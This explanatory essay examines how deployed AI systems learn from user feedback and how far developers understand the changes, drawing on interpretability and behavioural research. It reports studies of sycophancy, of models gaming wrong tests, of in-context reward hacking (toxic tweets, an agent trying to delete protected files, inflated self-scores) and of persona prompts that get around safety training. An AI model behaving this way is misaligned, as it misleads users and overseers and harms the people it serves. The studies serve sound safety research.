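# Learning from user feedback in deployed AI systems, and how far developers understand the result

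## What the claim says, and what it means to understand a trained model

An AI system learns from user feedback when its behaviour changes in response to the people who use it. The systems discussed here are large language models, which produce text one piece at a time, and the products companies build around them: chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, coding assistants, and agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. User feedback may be explicit, as when someone clicks a thumbs-up or corrects a mistake, or implicit, as when software records whether a programmer accepts, edits or abandons a suggested line of code.

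Developers use this feedback, and several have publicly admitted that they do not understand how their models work inside. Together, these facts suggest that AI systems learn from their users faster than their developers can follow. That claim could be true of only some kinds of learning. It has no definite meaning until we specify what changes, for whom, and which kind of understanding falls behind.

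### Making and using a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations on strings of numbers that stand for words. Its output depends on another set of numbers, the weights (or parameters), which determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Large models have billions or trillions of weights, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance. They start with random values and have the network guess the next word in snippets from an enormous collection of text. After each guess, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. Pretraining consists of trillions of these steps. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI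 Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

Pretraining yields a model that continues text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users. Developers train it on examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, some procedure gives the answer a score (the reward signal), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly, or from human preferences. Developers alternate between training and testing, saving versions of the weights called checkpoints, and one checkpoint eventually goes into a product. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software.

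When someone types a question, the network uses its weights, *θ*, to compute an answer. This produces temporary numbers, called activations, that belong to that one input. The model works from a text, *x*, made up of everything it has been given: the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the latest question. For every possible next word, it computes a probability, *p*(next word | *x*, *θ*). The software picks a word, adds it to *x* and repeats the process. In an ordinary chatbot, a conversation adds to *x* without changing *θ*. If a user writes "shorter, please" and the answers get shorter, they do so because *x* has changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, though the model file stays the same.

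*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) contains an experiment that depends on this distinction. The researchers trained a model on a stream of 20 facts, one at a time, so that the weights moved from *θ*₀ to *θ*₁ and onwards to *θ*₂₀. They then asked about each fact without showing it, so anything the model retained had to be in the weights. For comparison, they kept the original weights *θ*₀ and put the fact in the prompt with the question. A correct answer looks the same in both set-ups, but only training changes the model. When the fact is supplied in the prompt, it is gone once the prompt is deleted.

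### Four routes from feedback to behaviour

Since the output depends on *x* and *θ*, feedback has to change one or the other to affect it. The conversation itself changes *x* directly. Stored memory changes *x* later, when software adds relevant notes that it has kept outside the model. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes the usual problem without memory, which is that an agent that solves a difficult request today starts from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for a company that sells a remedy. In their system, the agent writes a short rule once it has learned whether a task succeeded, and any agent connected to the same store can search for that rule later. A correction from one customer can therefore change what another customer gets without changing the weights.

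Retraining changes *θ*. In periodic retraining, a developer gathers ratings and other data, trains a new checkpoint, tests it and swaps it in. Willison (2025), summarising OpenAI's account of how it updates ChatGPT, counts five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. OpenAI tries a promising checkpoint on a small number of users before releasing it more widely. An April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, but OpenAI soon withdrew the update because the model flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, with one default personality for all of them.

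Continuous retraining shortens the cycle to hours. The best-documented examples come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the retraining of Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) gives a similar account of Composer, the company's coding agent. Jain calls the approach unusual and writes that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months.

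| Route | What changes | How fast | For how many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The text the model works from, and so its activations | By the next reply, usually seconds | One, until the conversation ends |
| Stored memory | Notes outside the model, which software brings into later conversations | From the next conversation or task | Usually one; with a shared store like that of Tablan and colleagues, everyone connected to it |
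| Periodic retraining on ratings | The weights, in a new checkpoint | Weeks to months | Everyone who gets the new checkpoint: hundreds of millions for ChatGPT |
| Continuous retraining on live use | The weights, in a rapid series of checkpoints | 1.5 to 2 hours per step for Tab; about five hours for Composer | Everyone whose requests go to the current checkpoint |

For most routes in the table, the faster a route changes behaviour, the fewer people it affects. A conversation changes behaviour within seconds but only for one person, while a periodic update takes months and affects everyone. Continuous retraining is the exception because it affects all users within hours. The routes also differ in how easily a developer can inspect what changed. A memory note is a plain-language sentence that someone can read and delete, whereas a weight update makes small adjustments to billions of unlabelled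 numbers.

The routes also mix in practice. A retrained model may respond differently to corrections within a conversation, and a company may use the same conversations both to update the stored memory about a user and to train the next checkpoint. Understanding a change in behaviour therefore includes working out which route caused it.

### Three kinds of understanding

A developer who knows the training procedure can describe the network's design, the data, the reward signal and the order of the steps, and could run the training again. Predicting behaviour is a separate ability, which involves telling in advance how the model will respond to inputs that nobody has tried. Explaining the mechanism behind an output is a third ability, which involves identifying the computation inside the network that produced the output and showing that interfering with that computation changes the output.

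Someone can predict a model's behavior without being able to explain it, or explain it without being able to predict it. For example, someone who has tested a model on ten thousand customer complaints can predict fairly well how it will handle the next one without knowing how it produces its answers. A correct explanation of one answer, meanwhile, may be little help in predicting another.

In 2024, people noticed that language models said 9.11 was a bigger number than 9.9. The companies knew how they had trained these models, but that knowledge is not enough to predict the mistake or explain it afterwards. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a partial explanation found by Transluce, an independent research lab. The researchers had catalogued which kinds of text most strongly activate each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.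 When they asked that model the question, some of the strongest activations were at positions the catalogue linked to dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

The intervention changed the answer, so the result is evidence about a cause. It does not show why training led dates to interfere with a comparison of decimals, or which other questions are affected in the same way.

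*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a higher standard for understanding than any of this. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. An account of a mechanism that supports no successful prediction or intervention would not meet this definition. The standard is a good one for the field, but it is too coarse for judging a company that has to decide whether to release a particular update, because a company can predict a model's behaviour well but explain it poorly, and that difference affects what the company can safely do.

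### What developers and researchers report

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei discussed the models made by his company, Anthropic, and its competitors. He wrote that when such a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses certain words over others, or why it sometimes makes a mistake although it is usually accurate. He borrowed his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that these systems are "grown more than they are built". A footnote explains that developers choose the network's basic design, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the trellis and the amount of water, and the detailed structure then emerges by itself.

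Amodei thought the situation could be fixed. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its weights and activations, to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he expected a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about his optimism. But people with no stake in Anthropic's sales support his description of the problem.

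Sharkey and colleagues, about 30 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, made the point more generally in January 2025. They wrote that developers only have to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms the network learns. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves. In effect, it turned the numbers into angles and combined them. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, for a task they could define completely and a network far smaller than any commercial chatbot.

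Statements from 2026 are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The gap therefore includes prediction as well as mechanisms. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, says that the field lacks a fundamental understanding of why models produce their outputs and what makes them go wrong. It cites Amodei's essay in the same paragraph, so the two are not fully independent sources.

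In early September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests models for unintended goals, came closer to making a claim about pace. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him as writing that auditing models for such problems "is starting to get really hard", and that keeping up will take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. He was writing about increasingly capable models in general and did not single out learning from users. The same article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that no one fully understands the consequences of AI. His remark is about AI's effects on the world, so it is weak evidence on whether anyone can explain a model's outputs.

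### Looking inside and explaining

Anyone who has a model's weights can look inside it. For a closed model that is the developer, and for an open-weight model it is anyone who downloads the file. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers can in principle read every weight and record every activation for any prompt, which is more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. They can also edit a weight, or record activations from one prompt and insert them while the model processes another, to see what changes. But they cannot explain the model's behavior from these numbers or use them to work out how it will respond to new prompts.

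The list of all the multiplications and additions that led to an output is, in a sense, a complete account of it, but not a satisfying one. If Anyone Builds It, a website by advocates who consider advanced AI extremely dangerous, compares it to explaining a car's differential in terms of quantum fields. The explanation may be accurate, but a person who asks how the differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could state what each number in it meant. The site puts work on language models at less than a thousandth of that level of understanding. It admits that this figure was not calculated, but a reader can accept the contrast without accepting the figure.

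People have also made the opposite mistake. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in a 2023 briefing to the US president, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, conceded when pressed that it was untrue.

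Partial explanations fall between these extremes, and their worth is hard to judge. Researchers have found parts of networks with a readable meaning, but disagree about how much such findings show. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project, most often methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. About 44% reported that the explanations had helped significantly, and the same share reported not knowing how to check whether an explanation was good. The sample is small, but these answers suggest that people can find explanations useful without being able to tell whether they are right.

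### When learning outruns understanding

"Outrun" is a word about speed, so it should be possible to put times to it. Take a change in behaviour that user feedback has brought about, and call the time until the next such change reaches users *C*. Then measure how long the developer needs for each of three tasks:

- *N*, the time to notice that behaviour has changed;
- *F*, the time to find the cause in training, such as a particular reward signal or batch of data;
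- *E*, the time to explain the change mechanistically, in terms of what is different inside the network.

Learning outruns noticing if *N* is longer than *C*, the search for a cause if *F* is longer than *C*, and explanation if *E* is longer than *C*. Suppose a company releases a checkpoint every five hours, its monitoring catches an odd new habit in three hours, engineers need three days to trace the habit to a reward signal, and researchers need three months to explain it. Learning has outrun the search for a cause, because 14 more checkpoints go out in those three days, and it has outrun explanation, because several hundred go out in three months. It has not outrun noticing, which takes less time than the five hours between checkpoints.

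Developers don't have to notice a change they correctly predicted, so good prediction reduces *N* to zero. *C* is also partly the developer's choice. A company can stop releasing checkpoints until it has found the cause of a problem, or it can go back to an earlier checkpoint, which only requires noticing the problem. A short *C* also has a less obvious drawback. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, and that the real drawback of letting a released model keep learning is losing that certification. The paper presents a technique for avoiding this loss, so stressing the problem helps its case, but the reasoning is sound, because tests of one checkpoint are evidence about the next only to the extent that the two behave alike.

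Conversations need a different unit of measurement. A model's behaviour changes within seconds during a conversation, and this happens millions of times a day, so no developer will ever examine each case. Most of these changes disappear when the chat ends. It makes more sense to measure how long the developer takes to discover and explain a general tendency, such as giving way when a user insists on something false.

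The test is informative only if *E* means the time to an explanation good enough for a particular purpose, such as one that identifies which internal change produced a new habit and predicts where else the habit will appear. Nobody has a full explanation of any large language model, including models that have never been updated from user feedback. If *E* meant the time to a full explanation, every route would fail the test, and the result would show nothing about feedback.

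## How a model adapts to feedback within a conversation

When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction changes the text the model reads but not the model's weights. The correction can affect the answer only if information from it reaches the position where the model is producing new text. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, attention carries that information.

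### Attention and induction heads

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head multiplies the vector by matrices of fixed weights to get three further vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the current token's vector:

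change in token *j* = *P* Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ᵢ, where the shares *a*ᵢⱼ are the softmax of the scores *k*ᵢ · *q*ⱼ

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value, and *P* is another fixed matrix. The matrices are the same in every conversation, but the shares depend on the text. If a user has asked for metric units, a head can give the words of that request a large share whenever the model is about to state a distance. In a conversation without the request, there are no such words for the head to use.

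The best-understood use of attention is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. For example, a user might correct a name to "Priya Raman" early in a chat, and "Priya" might appear again much later. If each name is one token, a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the vector for the next one, so the vector for "Raman" records that "Priya" came before it. At the second "Priya", the induction head, in a later layer, produces a query that matches any token preceded by "Priya". "Raman" gets the highest attention score, the head copies its value to the current position, and "Raman" becomes more likely as the next token.

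An induction head predicts B after any sequence A B … A, even if the tokens are random and the sequence never occurred in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested for these heads by giving models a random sequence twice. They called a head an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's probability.

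Olsson and colleagues also claimed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. During a short phase early in training, induction heads formed and the models became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the network design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also occurred at that time. In small models, switching the heads off greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues rated its strength as "medium".

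Later work has strengthened the case in small models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer and proved that its training moves in only 19 dimensions, three of which account for the appearance of the induction head. They also showed that the time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the length of the text. The evidence is less clear in larger networks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that switched off all the induction heads in three models as they learned to predict artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A model with 3 billion got much worse but still beat chance, so something besides induction heads was contributing to its predictions.

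### In-context learning as gradient descent

Copying can explain why a model keeps using a corrected name, but it less obviously explains how a model works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new case. One account is that attention carries out a small version of training while the model reads. Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves each weight a step in the direction that reduces the error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that an attention layer can produce the result of such a step without changing any of its weights.

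Take a model with a single weight *w* that predicts *y* = *wx*, and two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). Its error is ½ Σ (*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)², and one step of gradient descent with step size *η* gives

new *w* = *w* − *η* Σ (*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)*xᵢ*

With a starting weight of 0, the sum is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10. With a step size of 0.2, the new weight is 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, and for the input 3 the model predicts 6. (Von Oswald and colleagues average over the examples instead of adding them up, so their version needs a step size of 0.4 to get the same answer.)

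Now leave the weight out and use linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. Let the keys be the inputs *xᵢ*, the values be the answers *yᵢ* and the query be the new input 3. The output is

0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

The two calculations agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples into a weight and then applies it to the new input, while attention compares the new input with each example and then adds up the results. With a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.2, both methods would predict 3, and the model would need more steps to reach the right answer.

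After showing that such a layer could exist, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on randomly generated problems of this type, and it behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent. Several layers resembled several steps, with some improvements on the plain method. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that a single linear layer can't do better than one such step on problems like these. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that transformers with more layers learn a variant that rescales the step in different directions.

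This account is hard to extend to a chatbot, because real models use softmax, read ordinary language and do not receive their examples as pairs of numbers. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) raises these objections, and von Oswald and colleagues expected to have explained only a limited part of a complex process. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) summarises work by other researchers showing that transformers can implement several standard statistical methods. But proof that a network could run a method is not evidence that a model trained on text does so.

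### Function vectors and Bayesian inference

A different account is based on models trained on language. A model given ten pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", followed by "early", will probably answer "late". Certain attention heads seem to compress the examples into one vector, called a task vector or function vector, that represents the task, here "give the opposite". To find these heads, researchers record each head's average output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffle the answers in new prompts, so the examples no longer show the task, and replace one head's output with its recorded average. If the model becomes more likely to answer correctly, that head was carrying information about the task.

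Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They removed selected heads by replacing their output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 language tasks. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy considerably more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads also seemed to reduce accuracy, but some of them scored highly as function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights reduced accuracy about as much as removing heads at random.

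Yin and Steinhardt disagree with Olsson and colleagues largely because they define in-context learning differently. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, while Yin and Steinhardt measured whether it could learn a task from ten examples. Induction heads mattered more for the first measure in all but the smallest models, and function-vector heads mattered more for the second. The two mechanisms are also related, since some heads began training as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, but none did the reverse. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue abstract patterns instead of literal ones, and treats their outputs as function vectors.

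The Bayesian account is about what the model computes overall, whichever heads do the work. On this view a model behaves as if it had a range of possible tasks in mind, each with a probability, and updated the probabilities as it read. The example (1, 2) fits both "double the number" and "add one". If "add one" was more probable to begin with, the best guess for 3 is 4. The second example, (2, 4), rules out "add one", and the best guess becomes 6. In general,

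*p*(answer | text) = Σ *p*(answer | task, text) × *p*(task | text), added up over the possible tasks

This account fits feedback well, because "no, that's not what I meant" is evidence about the task. But it explains less than the other accounts, because nearly any change in answers will fit some choice of starting probabilities. A developer would have to know those probabilities before the formula could predict much. The account is compatible with the others, since a function vector could be where a network stores the result of inference about the task.

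The causal evidence for all of this comes from experiments on models far smaller than commercial chatbots, and most of those experiments used worked examples. A user who says "that's wrong" objects without giving an example, so experiments on feedback itself are needed to show how models respond to it.

### Helpful and misleading corrections

Programming is convenient for studying feedback because software can check the result. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write a program, ran it on a few tests, and returned one failed test as feedback. The model could then revise the program up to eight times. The researchers used a separate set of hidden tests to check whether each version was correct. One of the models they had previously trained to revise code, a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, solved about 27% of problems at the first attempt, 35% after three revisions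 and 38.5% after eight.

More chances to think could account for part of that gain, so the researchers' experiment with wrong feedback is more revealing. They took 184 problems and swapped the expected answers of two tests in each, so no correct program could pass those two tests. A model that had already written a correct program might now receive a message that it had failed, even though the right response was to keep the program.

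When some of the tests given as feedback were wrong, all six models got worse as the exchange went on, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. For most of them, the largest drop came right after the first piece of feedback. GPT-5 then changed its program to suit wrong tests and often undid the change when a correct test came up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it had kept improving when all the tests were correct. The models had the same number of attempts in both cases, so the difference came from the content of the feedback.

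The mistakes were often hard to spot. For most models, the most common kind was a program that solved a different problem from the one set, which made up roughly 40% to 70% of cases. Crude tricks, such as hard-coding the wrong answer, were relatively rare overall. GPT-5 classified the mistakes and agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 examples they checked by hand. The pattern looks much like the Bayesian description, in which a failed test counts as evidence that the model had misunderstood the task, but the researchers did not look inside the models.

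Reinforcement learning appeared to make the 8-billion-weight models more susceptible. Such mistakes rose from 229 to 855 in Qwen3 and from 61 to 196 in another model. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because a mistake counted only if the program passed all the correct visible tests. When Chen and colleagues included wrong tests in the training, the numbers fell to 85 and 119. However, the more resistant Qwen3 did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with accurate feedback. Developers can train a model to defend its answers, but it may then be slower to accept valid corrections.

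A failed test differs from a user's objection in that it looks objective, and a programmer usually has good reason to trust it. Still, Chen and colleagues connect their findings to 2023 work by Wang and colleagues, in which models struggled to hold on to correct beliefs in debate-like exchanges. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged conversation between a user and Qwen 3 32B about whether the model was conscious. The model first answered cautiously, but the user kept rejecting its answers and mentioned that relatives were worried. Eventually the model told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." One staged conversation can show that persistence sometimes works, but not how often. Training on user ratings may also change a model's weights in a way that makes it more inclined to agree from the start.

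### Feedback loops and in-context reward hacking

Feedback that is accurate but incomplete can also cause trouble, especially when a model receives it repeatedly. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues described this as in-context reward hacking, in which a model improves its score on some measure during an interaction and causes harm that the measure leaves out. As Wan, Chen and colleagues recount in *LCO* (2026), GPT-4 rewrote tweets to attract more engagement and made them more toxic, though nobody had asked it to. An agent running on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete its task, also without being asked.

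Wan and colleagues repeated both kinds of test on four models. In the first, each model rewrote tweets over several rounds, and the researchers counted the runs in which toxicity tended to rise. In the second, each model used simulated tools to carry out tasks, and GPT-4 judged whether it had done something unsafe. The researchers also tried a remedy in which the model listed possible risks in advance, produced several candidate actions and combined the safer ones.

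| Model | Runs with rising toxicity | With the remedy | Unsafe behaviour in tool tasks | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 46.2% | 31.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 36.7% | 22.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 42.9% | 21.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 52.6% | 33.1% | 6.3% |

Random variation alone would make toxicity rise in about half the runs. The figure for GPT-3.5 is therefore less alarming than it looks, but those for GPT-4 and Llama are well above that level. The remedy seems to help, but how much is uncertain, because Wan and colleagues report 7.0% unsafe behaviour for GPT-3.5 with the remedy in one place and 2.1% in another. All four models are now old.

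The harm in these examples was a side effect, but Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that the loop could also fail at the task it was meant to improve. They started with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored an essay and suggested changes, another copy rewrote it, and the process ran five times. Three human readers then scored each essay by the same criteria, without knowing its revision history.

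When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, which were falling by the last round. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay on its own, gave scores close to the human ones. The model could therefore judge the essays reasonably well, and its scores were inflated because it had taken part in the conversation. The gap between model and human scores appeared when the writer and judge had seen the same number of earlier rounds, and became statistically insignificant when they had seen different numbers. Jane Pan and colleagues suspected that shared context led both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, which suggested that better models might be less vulnerable.

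The appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, in which agents repeatedly rewrote code to improve a measured score. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics chips, the score improved but performance on the real task did not. The same happened in 46.8% of attempts on a set of algorithm problems. Such an attempt may be useless rather than harmful, but the agent would report progress either way, and someone who saw only the score would believe it.

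### Drift in a model's persona

Long conversations can also change how a model presents itself. Post-training gives a chatbot a default persona, a helpful and fairly cautious assistant, and researchers call a gradual departure from this or another assigned role "persona drift". Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). They suggested attention decay as a cause, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) explains as the opening instructions having less influence as the conversation gets longer. This is plausible because attention weights must add up to 1, so later text can reduce the share left for the instructions.

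*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of long programming sessions, suggests that length can't be the whole explanation. The researchers collected 57 real sessions between people and coding agents. They copied a session at a given point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length. A model rated how closely each answer resembled the usual assistant style, on a scale from 0 to 3.

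Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drift was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. It also persisted after compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. Shuffled parts of the session, or text from an unrelated session, had a comparable effect, so the drift seems to come from real working material in general rather than from one particular history. However, the comparison of 23 models used a single session with Claude, so most of the models were continuing a conversation that another model had written.

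A coding agent that says it likes Python does little harm. But in chats without tools, the same histories led some models to ignore instructions about output format and write much longer answers. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and gave an example of the desired style restored the original manner in nearly all the models tested. Unrelated exchanges used as a placebo also had some effect, so the interruption itself may explain part of the improvement.

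In research published in January 2026, Lu and colleagues looked for the drift inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and had each character answer the same 240 questions under five different instructions. They averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's normal answers. They named the resulting direction in activation space the Assistant Axis. When they pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models became more willing to claim a human life story, and some began writing mystical prose.

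The researchers next simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models as the users. The activations stayed within the normal assistant range when users wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Ding and colleagues did find drift in coding, but their sessions were far longer and they measured the style of answers to personal questions, not activations, so the two results may not conflict.

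Using only the content of the last user message, a simple statistical model could account for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. "Drift" may therefore be a slightly misleading word, since it suggests that the language model gradually becomes unstable. In these conversations, the language model's position largely followed what the user had just written, and a practical question could bring it back. The history still matters indirectly, because the user's message also depends on what came before.

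To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move along it:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the activation vector, *v* is the Assistant Axis and *τ* is the lowest value allowed. If *v* has length 1 and the minimum is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 on the axis to 5 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. The researchers tested the limit on Qwen and Llama with prompts that use an invented character to get around safety training. The limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of general ability. When they replayed the conversation about consciousness with the limit in place, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusion.

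This is good evidence that the axis has a causal role, because changing the activations changed the behaviour. But the axis is an incomplete measure of danger. In a separate test, models far from the assistant end were more likely to answer harmful requests, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon personas lie about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. None of the three models was at the frontier when the study came out, and simulated users may behave differently from people in distress.

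### What a developer can predict and explain

Olsson and colleagues warned in 2022 that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long text. Developers can now anticipate some general tendencies, such as the risks from repeatedly optimising an incomplete score, from wrong test results and from emotionally intense conversations. It is much harder to predict how strong these effects will be in a new model. Ding and colleagues found that neither a model's family nor its reasoning ability predicted its drift well, so developers have to test each model separately.

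Developers can more easily trace a change in behavior to a particular message when a model adapts within a conversation than when feedback alters its weights. They can go back to an earlier point in the conversation, remove or reword a message, and run the same model again. They need to run it several times because the model chooses its words partly at random, but the work could take only an afternoon.

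Explaining how a model adapts takes far longer than observing that it does. Olsson and colleagues proposed induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning in 2022, but researchers still disagreed in 2025 about how much these heads contribute in models of a few billion weights. Lu and colleagues can show where an answer lies on the Assistant Axis and what happens when they hold that position fixed. They suggest that developers could monitor the position during live conversations, which might reveal trouble before a harmful answer appears. But researchers have not explained why a particular sentence from a user moves the activations as far as it does, even in the open models that Lu and colleagues studied.

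## How memory features carry feedback from one session to the next

A memory feature carries feedback into later conversations without changing the model's weights, *θ*. In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025) write the system's answer as *f*(*θ*, *M*, *q*), where *M* is the stored material and *q* is the new question. Feedback changes *M*, and the model then learns in context from the relevant parts of *M*.

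### What an assistant saves and what the user can see

ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, was a list of notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the software relied on strong cues to add a note, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and the notes tended to go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which draws on many past chats and writes memories without being asked. A more capable version, released in June 2026, revises memories as time passes, so a planned trip is recorded as a past one after its date.

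*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides memory systems into three steps. Extraction turns a conversation into short notes, retrieval finds the notes relevant to a new request, and formatting puts them into the prompt. Suppose a user working on a letter tells the assistant, "Use British spelling, the client is in London." The assistant complies because the instruction is in the conversation. Extraction later reduces the exchange to "User prefers British spelling". A month later, the user asks for a cover letter for a job in Chicago. Retrieval finds the note, formatting places it above the request, and the assistant writes the letter in British spelling. Every step worked, but the note left out the reason for the instruction, so the model had no information that British spelling was meant for the London client.

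OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources ChatGPT may draw on when it responds, including past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT selects what seems relevant. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, though the summary omits some details. A list of sources may also appear below an answer, but OpenAI warns that it may not include every factor that shaped the response.

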